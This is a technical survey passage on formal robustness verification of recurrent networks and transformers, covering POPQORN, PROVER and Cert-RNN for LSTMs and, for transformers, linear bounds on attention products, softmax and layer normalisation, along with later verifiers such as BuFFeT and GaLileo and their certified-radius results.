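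POPQORN chooses its bounding planes by solving a constrained optimisation problem with gradient descent. It first finds the ranges of the gates and states by applying the same bounding procedure to earlier steps.

In the backward pass, the verifier replaces each entry of the last hidden state with a plane in y_o and the cell state. It then replaces the cell state with planes in y_f, y_i, y_g and the previous cell state. At each replacement, the sign of the coefficient determines whether it uses the lower or upper plane, as with the lines around a ReLU. Since the four y vectors are affine functions of the current word and the previous hidden state, the new bound is linear in that word and the previous hidden and cell states. The verifier repeats these steps until it reaches the initial states, which are constants. Ko and colleagues derive similar bounds for gated recurrent units (GRUs), a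 related design.

### Do small radii mark important words?

Ko and colleagues applied POPQORN to LSTMs that classify questions by the kind of answer they require, such as an entity or a location. They perturbed the embedding of one word at a time and computed, for each word, the largest l2 radius within which they could certify that no other category would win. They call the words with the smallest radii sensitive. The three most sensitive words included "name" in a question classified as "entity" and "mountain" in one classified as "location". They take this as a sign that certified radii could show which words matter to a classifier.

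The examples are suggestive, but a certified radius can be small either because the margin falls quickly when the word's embedding moves or because the relaxation is loose at that position. Attacking the same word would help to separate these causes. If the attack succeeds just outside the certified radius, the word is sensitive. If it succeeds only much further away, the small radius may be due mainly to a loose relaxation.

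A word's position also affects how loose the bound is. When only word k changes, every state before step k is known exactly, so relaxation errors begin at step k. In a 20-word question, a change to the first word passes through 20 relaxed steps, compared with one for the last word. Early words may therefore get smaller certified radii even if the network is no more sensitive to them.

Ko and colleagues found a similar pattern in another experiment. They certified single points in handwritten digits recorded as sequences of pen movements, and later points generally had larger radii. Their explanation is that each movement shifts all the points after it, so an early change distorts more of the digit. Looser bounds for early points would produce the same pattern, but they cannot fully explain it, because the starting point of a "1" had a relatively large radius even though its effect passes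 through every step.

### Faster and tighter planes

POPQORN runs a gradient search for every bounding plane, which is slow and does not guarantee the best plane. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen et al., 2020) replaces this search with a small linear program in a verifier called PROVER. To find a lower plane, PROVER samples points from the rectangle of possible inputs and chooses the three coefficients that minimise the total gap between the plane and the product at these points, while keeping the plane below the product at each one.

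The plane may still rise above the product between the sampled points, so PROVER finds the largest violation and lowers the plane by that amount, which makes it sound everywhere in the rectangle. The largest violation can occur only at a corner or where the relevant derivatives vanish, so finding it needs no further search. For sigmoid(x) · y, it cannot occur in the interior. The second derivative in y is zero and the mixed derivative is not, so the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives is negative and any flat point inside the rectangle is a saddle. For sigmoid(x) · tanh(y), the interior candidates are the roots of a fourth-degree polynomial. As the number of samples grows, the plane approaches the one that leaves the smallest volume between itself and the product.

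As with ReLU relaxations, the plane with the smallest gap may not give the best bound on the margin. PROVER therefore computes five candidate planes, one by sampling the whole rectangle and four by sampling the triangles formed by its diagonals. It then uses their weighted average. Since the weights are non-negative and add up to one, the average of sound planes is also sound. Gradient descent adjusts the weights for all the products together to raise the bound on the margin.

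Ryou and colleagues illustrate this with a single LSTM cell whose input lies between −1.2 and 1.2. The planes with the smallest volume give a lower bound of −0.11 on the margin, so the proof fails. The weighted planes give a bound of 0.01, so the proof succeeds. The exact minimum is about 0.10, so the weighted planes still leave most of the margin unproved.

PROVER certified inputs to speech classifiers that POPQORN was too slow to handle, and to a motion-sensor classifier with four LSTM layers of 256 units. Its tests covered speech, motion data and images, but no text. The method does not depend on the kind of input, although the speech experiments added relaxations for audio processing.

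Cert-RNN instead uses zonotopes, which represent each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. If one value is 1 + e and another is 2 + e, the second minus the first is exactly 1, whereas separate intervals would allow anything from −1 to 3. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) attributes Cert-RNN's advantage over POPQORN to preserving these correlations and to handling nonlinear operations faster. *RNN-Guard* (2023) also rates Cert-RNN as more precise and efficient than POPQORN. But POPQORN's linear bounds also track shared inputs, so correlations alone may not explain the improvement. These comparisons also don't show whether Cert-RNN is tighter than PROVER. Ryou and colleagues chose DeepPoly's bounds for PROVER because they consider them more precise than zonotopes for neural networks.

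### Long texts

Every recurrent step adds relaxation error and passes on the error from earlier steps. In a simple model, each step multiplies the existing error by w and adds a new error δ. With w = 0.8, the total never exceeds 5δ. With w = 1, it reaches 14δ after 14 steps and 100δ after 100. With w = 1.2, it reaches 59δ after 14 steps.

In a real LSTM, δ also grows, because errors in one step widen the input ranges of the next, and wider ranges force the bounding planes further from the product. A forget gate well below 1 reduces old errors along with the old cell state. But to retain information about an early word over many steps, an LSTM needs forget gates close to 1, which also preserve the errors.

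Ko and colleagues measured certified radii on MNIST digits that the networks processed in 4, 7 or 14 steps. The table gives average l-infinity radii for networks with 32 hidden neurons, and the average distance at which an attack succeeded.

| Network | Steps | Certified radius | Attack distance | Attack ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.2561 | 13 |
| Simple recurrent | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.2424 | 19 |
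| Simple recurrent | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.2891 | 35 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

For the LSTM, the certified radius halves between 4 and 14 steps, while the attack distance rises by almost a quarter and the CLEVER estimate rises from 0.077 to 0.122. Neither figure proves that the true radius stayed the same, and each row describes a separately trained network. Still, we would expect this pattern if the bounds became looser with each step. Network width mattered much less. In the simple recurrent network with 4 steps, going from 32 to 128 hidden neurons raised the ratio only from 13 to 15.

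The running time also grows with input length. On a server with 16 graphics processors, POPQORN took about 4 hours for 1,000 digits with 4-step LSTMs (roughly 14 seconds per digit) and about a day with 14-step LSTMs (roughly 86 seconds per digit). If the time then grew in proportion to the number of steps, a 100-word review would take about 10 minutes. Faster growth is likely, because the verifier computes ranges for every step and each range requires its own backward pass through the earlier steps.

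If a recurrent classifier processes padding after a short text, each padding position adds another relaxed step between the perturbed word and the margin, which can loosen the bound further. Padding before the text adds no relaxation error because the states there are constant. In a convolutional classifier, the number of layers between a word and the margin does not depend on the length of the text, so a longer text does not add relaxed steps between them.

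## Bounding self-attention and layer normalisation

In a transformer, too, a longer text adds no layers between a word and the margin, but self-attention in every layer lets each position draw on all the others, not only its neighbours. The network computes from the words themselves how much each position contributes. Attention therefore multiplies computed values together, as the gates of an LSTM do, and it does so for every pair of positions.

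In 2020, Shi and colleagues published the first verifier for transformers. They identified two difficulties. The network multiplies or divides one perturbed quantity by another, and a change to one word affects every position. Their bounds for the products inside attention are still the usual baseline. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) both compare newer bounds with them.

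### One attention head

An attention head multiplies each word's vector x_i by three weight matrices, which gives a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. It compares queries with keys and uses the results to mix the values:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d
w_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_in))
z_i = w_i1 v_1 + … + w_in v_n

Here n is the number of positions and d is the number of entries in a key. Softmax turns the scores s_ij, which can be any numbers, into positive weights w_ij that add up to 1 for each i. The output z_i is the average of the values using these weights.

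Suppose a text has two words and the scores for position 1 are 1 and 0. The exponentials are 2.72 and 1, which add up to 3.72, so the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the values are the single numbers 2 and −1, the output is 1.46 − 0.27 = 1.19.

A transformer layer runs several heads side by side, combines their outputs with another weight matrix and adds the result to x_i. It then sends each position's vector through a small feed-forward network. Earlier sections have already supplied bounds for that part. For attention, the verifier splits each head into simple operations:

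| Step | Operation | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values | affine map | exact |
| Scores | products, then a sum | planes for each product |
| Exponentials | exp | two lines |
| Sum of exponentials | sum | exact |
| Reciprocal of the sum | 1/x | two lines |
| Weights | exponential times reciprocal | planes |
| Output | weights times values, then a sum | planes for each product |

Self-attention involves far more products than exponentials or reciprocals. With 20 words and 64 entries in each key and value, one head computes 25,600 products for its scores and another 25,600 for its outputs, but only 400 exponentials and 20 reciprocals.

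### Planes for a product

POPQORN searches for its bounding planes by gradient descent, which would be slow for tens of thousands of products. Shi and colleagues use a formula instead. Let x lie between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Neither x − l_x nor y − l_y can be negative, so their product cannot be negative either. Multiplying out and rearranging gives the lower plane:

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y.

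The upper plane comes from the product of x − l_x and u_y − y in the same way:

xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y.

For x in [1, 3] and y in [−1, 2], the plane −x + y + 1 bounds the product xy from below, and the plane 2x + y − 2 bounds it from above. At (1, −1), the lower plane and the product are both −1. At (3, 2), the lower plane is 0 but the product is 6.

| x | y | Lower plane | Product | Upper plane |
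|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The gap between the product and its lower plane is (x − 1)(y + 1), so the plane is exact along two edges of the rectangle, x = 1 and y = −1. The gap averages 1.5 over the rectangle. Interval arithmetic would use the constant −3 as the lower bound, with an average gap of 4.

Shi and colleagues prove that no plane has a smaller average gap. Huang and colleagues write this minimum average gap as the product of the two half-widths, which here is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. A different pair of planes, which are exact along other edges, has the same average gap, and later verifiers combine the two pairs.

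The gap is a product of two widths, so halving both ranges divides it by four. These planes are therefore much tighter for small perturbations than for large ones, at least for a single product with known ranges. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) notes that nobody has established how fast the error shrinks for verifiers that propagate linear bounds through a whole transformer.

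An attention score is a sum of products, so their gaps add up. If all 64 entries of a query and a key have half-widths of 0.1, each product has an average gap of 0.01. The 64 gaps then average 0.64 in total, and dividing by √64 leaves 0.08. The score's largest possible gap is 0.32, four times the average, because each product's gap at its worst corner is the product of the full widths rather than the half-widths.

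In the first layer, most of these products need no relaxation. Suppose only the embedding of word 5 changes in a 20-word text. Of the 400 scores, 361 do not involve word 5 and stay constant. Another 38 compare word 5 with a fixed word, so one factor of every product is constant and the planes are exact. Only the score of word 5 with itself involves products of two changing quantities.

After the first layer, every position's vector depends on word 5, because every position attends to it. All 400 scores in the second layer therefore contain products of two changing quantities, whose ranges already include the errors from the first layer.

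### From scores to weights

The exponential is convex, so its chord over an interval is a valid upper bound there and any of its tangents is a valid lower bound. For example, for scores s from 0.5 to 1.5, the tangent at the midpoint is 2.72s. At s = 0.5, this tangent is 1.36 and the exponential is 1.65.

The choice of tangent matters more for wide ranges because the next step takes a reciprocal. Between −2 and 2, the tangent at the midpoint is 1 + s, which is −1 at the left end. This lower bound is sound but useless there, since the exponential is never negative. If several such bounds enter the sum, the lower bound on the sum may be zero or negative. No line can bound 1/x from above on a range that reaches down to zero, so the calculation would fail.

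The tangent to the exponential at a point t crosses zero at t − 1, so the verifier must choose t below l + 1, where l is the lowest score, to keep the lower line positive over the whole range. Shi and colleagues use the midpoint of the range when it is below l + 1 and a point just below l + 1 otherwise. This restriction has no effect on ranges narrower than 2 but reduces accuracy on wider ones. For scores between −2 and 2, it moves the point of contact from 0 to about −1. At a score of 2, this lowers the line from 3 to about 1.5, while the exponential is 7.4.

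Every exponential has a positive lower bound, so their sum is positive. The reciprocal of a positive number also curves upwards, so the verifier again bounds it with a chord above and a tangent below. A tangent at the midpoint needs no further condition to stay positive over the whole range. The verifier then bounds the attention weight by applying the planes described earlier to the product of the exponential and the reciprocal.

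Applying these steps to the two-word example shows how strongly the result depends on the range of the scores. The second score stays at 0 while the first varies around 1. The table gives upper bounds on the first word's weight, with the exponential as x and the reciprocal as y in the plane formula.

| Range of the first score | True highest weight | Linear bounds | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.741 | 0.747 | 0.797 |
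| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.818 | 1.61 | 1.69 |

IBP divides the largest exponential by the smallest sum, although the exponential is part of the sum and both grow together. For the narrow range, linear bounds preserve almost all of this dependence, and their error is 0.006, about a tenth of IBP's. For the wide range, they are hardly better than IBP, and both allow a weight far above 1, which is impossible for softmax. The linear bounds lose precision because they relax the exponential, the reciprocal and the product in turn. Newer softmax bounds reduce this loss, and *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) reports that they verify more inputs than the existing linear bounds.

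The last step multiplies the weights by the values and adds the results. Here the verifier also loses the constraint that the weights add up to 1, because it relaxes each weight separately. If both words had the value 5, the output would be 5 whatever the scores were. But the relaxed weights can add up to more or less than 1, so the verifier's bounds on the output would extend above and below 5.

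### Forward inside attention, backward elsewhere

The backward mode usually gives tighter bounds than the forward mode, but in a transformer it needs much more memory. Each output vector of self-attention depends on the input vectors at all n positions. Bounding every output position with a backward pass therefore requires a coefficient matrix for each pair of output and input positions, or n² matrices.

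The forward mode expresses each position's vector directly in terms of the perturbed embeddings. If only one word is perturbed, the verifier needs one matrix per position, so a 20-word text needs 20 matrices instead of 400. Both counts double because each mode uses separate matrices for the lower and upper bounds.

Layers outside attention treat each position separately, so a backward pass through the feed-forward part also needs only n matrices. Shi and colleagues therefore use the forward mode inside attention and the backward mode everywhere else. When a backward pass reaches an attention layer, the verifier substitutes the linear functions that the forward pass already computed there. The result is linear in the perturbed embeddings, and concretisation turns it into a number.

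This reduces the number of stored matrices by a factor of n, but only when few words are perturbed. If all 20 words could be perturbed, the forward mode would need a matrix for each pair of a position and a perturbed word, which brings the count back to 400.

To find out what the combination costs in precision, Shi and colleagues ran all three versions on Yelp reviews, with perturbations measured in l2:

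| Method | Average certified radius | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.599 | 12.4 |
| Backward only | 0.947 | 140.4 |
| Combined | 0.946 | 26.0 |

The combined method certifies a radius within 0.001 of the purely backward method's in less than a fifth of the time. The purely forward method is faster still, but its radius is more than a third smaller. Most of the benefit of backward substitution in these networks therefore comes from the layers outside attention.

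Such a near-tie is easiest to achieve in the first layer, where queries, keys and values are exact linear functions of the embeddings, so the forward mode starts without error. Later attention layers start from bounds that already contain errors, so the comparison does not guarantee that the two methods stay equally tight in deeper networks.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Transformers normally rescale each position's vector after attention and again after the feed-forward part. This operation, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

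output_i = g_i (x_i − μ) / σ + b_i, with σ = √(average of (x_j − μ)² + c).

The network learns the gains g_i and biases b_i, and the small constant c prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean is linear, so a verifier can do it exactly. Dividing by σ is nonlinear because σ depends on the same perturbed vector as the numerator.

The vector (1, −1, 1, −1) has mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 1. Suppose the verifier is given only the bound that each mean-centred entry can change by up to 0.5. The absolute values of the entries then lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and so does σ. Dividing the highest possible entry, 1.5, by the lowest possible σ, 0.5, gives an upper bound of 3 for the normalised entry.

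If each entry can change by up to 1, every entry's range includes zero. The bounds then no longer exclude the case where all four entries are zero, so the lower limit of σ falls to √c. With c = 0.00001, the reciprocal of σ can be as large as 316. The first entry can be as large as 2, so the upper limit on its normalised value is 632.

The true value is always far smaller. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that no normalised entry, before gain and bias, can exceed √(d − 1) in absolute value, where d here is the length of the vector. For four entries, the limit is 1.73. Separate ranges for the numerator and denominator allow an entry of 2 to occur with a standard deviation σ near zero, which is impossible because an entry of that size makes σ large.

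Linear relaxation still has this problem. It keeps the dependence of σ on the embeddings, but the chord that bounds 1/σ from above starts at the reciprocal of the lowest possible σ. When that value is very large, the chord is a loose bound over most of the range. A verifier could cap each normalised entry at √(d − 1), which is about 16 for a vector of 256 numbers, but this bound is constant, so using it would discard the dependence on the words, as IBP does.

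Shi and colleagues changed the network instead. Their version of layer normalisation subtracts the mean and applies the gains and biases, but leaves out the division. The whole layer is then an affine map, and its bounds are exact. For one-layer Yelp models, the average l2 figures with and without the division were roughly as follows:

| Layer normalisation | Distance to nearest class-changing word | Certified radius | Share |
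|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15 | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| Without division | 1.0 | 0.48 | 48% |

Removing the division made the certified radius more than twenty times as large but reduced the distance to the nearest class-changing word by a factor of about fifteen. These changes suggest opposite conclusions about robustness, and neither comparison is reliable, because the two networks' embeddings need not have the same scale. Standard normalisation cancels the overall scale of its input almost completely, so a network that normalises its embeddings straight away could have embeddings ten times as large, with the same predictions and all distances multiplied by ten.

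The share in the last column does not depend on that scale. It rises from about a tenth of one per cent to almost half, so the change made the bounds tighter relative to the network's own embedding distances. This rise does not show that the modified classifier is more robust than the standard one.

Other researchers have also changed or simplified layer normalisation. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) uses a linear form of it in experiments with an exact verifier. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* holds the scale of the final normalisation fixed when it bounds what one head contributes to the margin. This makes the head easier to study, but the resulting bound does not cover the perturbation's effect on the scale.

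Removing the division need not reduce accuracy much. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports that recent work removed layer normalisation from GPT-2-family models with little loss after fine-tuning (further training). However, Shi and colleagues' certificates hold only for their modified networks, not for a standard transformer applied to the same reviews.

### Certified radii at one, two and three layers

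The main experiment used such networks with one to three layers on Yelp and SST, with one word moving at a time. The table gives the average certified l2 radius as a share of the average distance to the nearest class-changing word:

| Layers | Yelp | SST |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 69% |
| 2 | 14% | 50% |
| 3 | 7% | 29% |

The certified radii were much larger than those from IBP, but they fell quickly with depth. On Yelp, the certified radius dropped from 0.48 with one layer to 0.072 with three, while the distance to the nearest class-changing word hardly changed, from about 1.0 to 1.09. At least part of the drop is probably due to looser bounds, because from the second layer on, nearly every product in attention involves two varying factors, and their ranges are wider. A deeper network might also have a decision boundary closer to the text, in directions where no word lies.

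These percentages make the bounds look looser than they are, because the word search skips the points between words. The effect can be large in a space with many dimensions.

Even when the bounds are exact, as they are for a linear classifier, the certified radius can be much smaller than the distance to the nearest word that changes the class. Suppose that embeddings have 256 dimensions and that the decision boundary is 0.3 away from a word. The verifier certifies the full 0.3. A replacement word changes the class only if it lies at least 0.3 further in the direction of the boundary. If the replacements lie in random directions, the distance moved in that direction is typically only a sixteenth of the total distance between the two words. Even for the best-aligned of 10,000 words, it is only about a quarter. The nearest class-changing word would then be about 1.2 away, and the certified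 radius would be about 25% of that.

Word embeddings are not random, and training may place words of opposite sentiment on opposite sides of the boundary, which would make the effect smaller. The 48% for one-layer Yelp models is still a lower limit on the average share of the true radius that the verifier recovered. The 7% for three-layer models is harder to interpret, because it could result from loose bounds, a boundary that lies between the words, or both.

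With only 10 texts per dataset, small differences between the figures mean little, but the fall from 48% to 7% is too large to dismiss as sampling noise. Later verifiers aimed to reduce this fall. One of them, described in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, certified average radii 28 times as large as those of the state of the art at the time.

### Two words at once

When Shi and colleagues perturbed two words instead of one, the average l2 radius of the one-layer SST model fell by about half. We would expect roughly this drop even from exact bounds, because the margin falls twice as fast if both words have equally long coefficient vectors.

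Perturbing a second word also adds some relaxation error. It raises the number of first-layer attention scores that multiply two changing quantities from one to four, because each perturbed word is scored against itself and the other. The figures don't measure this added error separately, since the two-word runs also used shorter sentences.

Measuring the gap is also harder when two words change. A 20-word text has 190 pairs of positions, and with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each pair allows 100 million combinations of replacements. Trying them all, as in the one-word experiment, is no longer practical. The verifier's computation for each pair grows only modestly, because the bound contains one more coefficient vector and the calculation does not use the vocabulary.

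### Ranking words by their radius

Like Ko and colleagues, Shi and colleagues asked whether a small certified radius marks a word that matters to the prediction. They could check the answer better because SST contains human sentiment ratings for individual words. A word's importance in a sentiment task can be estimated from how far its rating is from neutral.

They ranked the words of each sentence in three ways: by certified radius, by the distance to the nearest replacement that changes the predicted class, and by the size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes as the embedding changes. The words with the smallest certified radii carried stronger sentiment, on average, than the words ranked first by either of the other methods. The words with the largest certified radii were close to neutral.

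This evidence is stronger than the examples from recurrent networks, partly because of the human ratings and partly because of the architecture. In a transformer, every word passes through the same number of layers, so an early word's radius does not shrink just because more relaxed steps follow it, as it can in an LSTM. The bounds may still be looser for some words than for others. If looseness shrinks all the radii in a sentence by a similar factor, their ranking stays the same even when the radii are far too small.

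## Tighter relaxations of attention

Since 2020, researchers have tried to make the certified radius shrink less as networks get deeper by replacing individual relaxations in Shi and colleagues' verifier. Some bound the products in attention with tighter planes. Others bound softmax as a single function, or track the uncertainty that several neurons share.

### An opposite plane for every product

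In the running example, with x between 1 and 3 and y between −1 and 2, the 2020 verifier's lower plane for xy is −x + y + 1, which is 6 too low at the corner (3, 2). The same argument applied to u_x − x and u_y − y gives an opposite plane:

xy ≥ u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y.

In this example, this plane is 2x + 3y − 6. It is exact along the lines x = 3 and y = 2, but it is 6 too low at (1, −1). The average of the two planes, 0.5x + 2y − 2.5, is also a valid lower bound.

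| x | y | Product | 2020 plane | Opposite plane | Halfway plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −7 | −4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

All three planes have the same average gap, 1.5, so they are tied under Shi and colleagues' criterion. Huang and colleagues point out that the proof depends on the gap at the input where the margin is lowest, and nobody knows that input in advance.

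Taking the higher of the first two planes at each point would cut the average gap to 0.5, but the resulting bound bends where the planes meet, so it is no longer linear. Keeping both planes for every product would double the number of combinations with each additional product. Newer verifiers therefore search for one good plane between the two.

### BuFFeT and alpha-CROWN

Liu and colleagues reduce the choice of plane to the relaxation of a ReLU. If L1 is the 2020 plane and L2 the opposite one, the higher of the two is

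max(L1, L2) = L1 + ReLU(L2 − L1).

In the example, the input to this ReLU is 3x + 2y − 7. Their verifier, BuFFeT (May 2026), replaces the ReLU with a lower line of slope α between 0 and 1, which gives the plane

(1 − α) L1 + α L2.

A slope of 0 gives the 2020 plane and a slope of 1 the opposite plane. The upper planes work in the same way.

One version, r-BuFFeT, sets α to 0 or 1 by the area rule that CROWN and DeepPoly use for ordinary ReLUs, but this rule often doesn't determine α. If the verifier uses only the separate ranges of x and y, the ReLU's input always runs from minus the area of the rectangle to plus the area (here from −6 to 6), so the two slopes tie. The rule can select one plane over the other only when the input range accounts for how x and y depend on the embeddings. Even then, query–key products in the first layer tie, because queries and keys are exact linear functions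 of the embeddings and the perturbation ball is symmetric. This may be why r-BuFFeT did about as well as the 2020 verifier on one-layer SST models.

The other version, o-BuFFeT, adapts alpha-CROWN (Xu, Zhang and others, 2021). Alpha-CROWN treats the slope of each unstable ReLU's lower line as a variable and adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to raise the lower bound on the margin. Suppose the margin is ReLU(z) − 0.4z + 0.1, with z between −1 and 3. Its true minimum is 0.1, at z = 0. The area rule gives slope 1 and the bound 0.6z + 0.1, which falls to −0.5 at z = −1. Slope 0 gives a minimum of −1.1, at z = 3. Slope 0.4 cancels the z terms and gives the exact minimum.

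The search can stop at any time and still give a valid bound, but it helps only where the calculation uses a lower line. In the two-neuron classifier for "good", the calculation used the unstable neuron's upper line, so alpha-CROWN would leave the certified radius at 0.5. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* also shows that relaxing one operation at a time leaves some looseness no matter which slopes are chosen.

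Liu and colleagues tested both versions on ten sentiment classifiers. Eight were transformers with one, two, three or six layers, trained on SST or Yelp, and two were TinyBERT models, which are small four-layer versions of BERT. They ran 140 tasks on each model, 1,400 in all, and perturbed one word per task under the l1 norm.

The gains grew with depth. In the best individual cases with six layers, the rule-based r-BuFFeT certified radii 1.8 times as large as the 2020 verifier's, and the optimised o-BuFFeT 3.6 times as large. For TinyBERT, the largest ratio was about 2.7. However, r-BuFFeT did worse than the 2020 verifier on a few tasks, and o-BuFFeT did worse on one.

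The optimised version takes a great deal of time to reach this precision. The table gives the average time in seconds to find one radius on SST.

| Model | 2020 verifier | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |

Some of that time goes into recovering from a poor start. On one Yelp task, o-BuFFeT began with random slopes, and its margin bound became positive after about 100 steps but did not exceed the 2020 verifier's until about step 600. On another task, o-BuFFeT took about 800 steps to certify a radius that the 2020 verifier could not. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from the 2020 planes instead.

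### Tangents and interpolation

Huang and colleagues had already tried a similar starting point. Their AAAI 2026 paper describes two families of adjustable planes. One consists of all weighted averages of L1 and L2, the same planes that BuFFeT reaches through the ReLU. They start their optimisation close to the 2020 planes.

The other family comes from a curved bound. Let m_x and m_y be the midpoints of the two ranges, and h_x and h_y their half-widths. Then

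xy ≥ xy + (h_y / 2h_x)(x − m_x)² + (h_x / 2h_y)(y − m_y)² − h_x h_y.

The right-hand side is convex, so every plane tangent to it is also a valid lower bound. In the example, the curved bound is exact at all four corners and 1.5 too low at the centre, with an average gap of 1.0. Huang and colleagues prove that no convex quadratic lower bound has a smaller average gap.

The advantage disappears when the verifier takes a tangent, which it must do to keep its bounds linear. The tangent at (2.5, 1.25) is 2x + 3y − 6.75, which is parallel to the opposite plane and lies 0.75 below it. A short calculation shows that, for every tangent point in the rectangle, some average of L1 and L2 is at least as high as the tangent plane everywhere. The interpolated family is therefore never worse for a single product with known ranges.

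The experimental results are mostly consistent with this. Huang and colleagues trained transformers with one to three layers and certified 60 word positions on Yelp and 50 on SST. The table gives the average certified l2 radii.

| Dataset | Layers | 2020 planes | Tangent planes | Interpolated planes | Gain from interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 | 5.4% |
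| Yelp | 2 | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 | 4.9% |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 | 8.8% |
| SST | 1 | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 | 0.5% |
| SST | 2 | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 | 2.2% |
| SST | 3 | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 | 3.0% |

The interpolated family contains the 2020 planes, so perfect optimisation would never give a worse result, but the search does not always find the best setting. On one-layer SST models in the l1 norm, the 2020 planes gave the largest radius at 22 positions and the interpolated planes at 21. One check at a fixed radius took up to 100 seconds for a three-layer network, compared with up to 21 seconds for the 2020 verifier.

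Huang and colleagues report gains of a few per cent, much smaller than BuFFeT's factor of 3.6, although the planes are the same. Their figures, however, are averages on shallow networks, while the 3.6 is the best single result on six layers. The extra depth probably matters as well, because tighter ranges in one layer allow tighter planes in the next.

### Softmax as one function

The 2020 verifier relaxes an exponential, a reciprocal and their product to bound each attention weight. The product is unnecessary, because a weight depends only on the differences between scores:

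w_1 = 1/S, where S = 1 + exp(s_2 − s_1) + … + exp(s_n − s_1).

For the wider score range in the earlier two-word example, this form lowers the linear upper bound from 1.61 to 0.85. Plain interval arithmetic gives the exact maximum, 0.818, with this form because the changing score appears only once.

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, by Dennis Wei and colleagues (2023), goes further by keeping the curved shape of softmax for longer. Let p and P be the lowest and highest values that the weight can take. The first upper bound keeps the sum of exponentials exact and relaxes only the reciprocal, by its chord:

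w_1 ≤ p + P − p P S.

The other starts from the logarithm of the weight, which is −log S and needs no relaxation for an upper bound. Only the final exponential is replaced by a chord:

w_1 ≤ p + (P − p)(−log S − log p)/(log P − log p).

Wei and colleagues prove that the logarithmic upper bound is always at least as tight as the reciprocal one, which is always at least as tight as the linear one. In an example with two words, one word's score is fixed at 0 and the other's varies between −2 and 2. The upper bounds on the second word's weight when its score is 0 are as follows.

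| Upper bound | Value |
|---|---|
| True weight | 0.500 |
| Logarithmic | 0.665 |
| Reciprocal | 0.790 |
| Constant (highest possible weight) | 0.881 |
| Linear, one step at a time | 0.912 |

The linear bound is worse here than a constant. Wei and colleagues found the same problem in simulations, where the linear upper bound's average gap on small weights was at least ten times the constant's.

CROWN-style verifiers need linear bounds, so Wei and colleagues replace each curved bound with its tangent plane at the midpoint of the score ranges. The plane is close to the curved bound only near that midpoint. In the example, the tangent to the logarithmic bound reaches 1.05 at a score of 2, where the true weight is 0.88.

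The tangents helped more on image classifiers with attention than on a text classifier. For a medium-sized network that classifies handwritten digits, they raised the share of certified images from 30.0% to 71.6% at a perturbation of 5/256 per pixel. For a transformer on SST-2, the two-class version of SST, the best tangents raised the share of certified texts from 45.0% to 47.2% at an l-infinity radius of 0.1, and the methods tied at radii of 0.02 and 0.04. The linear baseline in these tests already used the difference form of softmax and combined the best features of earlier bounds, so the gain over the 2020 verifier could be larger.

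### GaLileo

In *GaLileo* (2024), Zhang, Shen and colleagues look for bounding planes in all the scores at once, without first deriving a curved bound. Their method relies on softmax being monotone, meaning that a word's weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score. The lower plane starts at the corner of the score ranges where the weight is lowest. Its slope in each score is the smaller of the derivative at that corner and the slope of the chord along the edge where only that score varies. The computation grows only linearly with the number of words.

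Zhang and colleagues report certified radii up to 3.24 times as large as the 2020 verifier's on SST and Yelp, with similar running times. They also certify perturbations of three or more words at once.

However, the published formula does not always give a valid bound. For example, consider two words whose scores lie between 0 and 1 for the first and between −1 and 0 for the second. The first word's weight is lowest, at 0.5, when both scores are 0. The formula gives a slope of magnitude 0.231 for each score, so when the first score is 1 and the second is −1, the lower bound is 0.5 + 0.231 + 0.231 = 0.962, which exceeds the true weight of 0.881. Each slope is valid when only one score changes, but when both change, softmax flattens and the weight rises by less than the sum of the two separate increases. Unless the software uses different slopes from those in the paper, its radii are not proven.

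### The limit of score intervals

Bounding each weight well still leaves a problem, because the next step combines the weights with the values. The lowest sum of weighted values rarely occurs when each weight separately takes its worst value. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve this combined problem exactly. Given a range for each score and a fixed coefficient c_j for each word, they find the lowest possible value of

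c_1 w_1 + … + c_n w_n.

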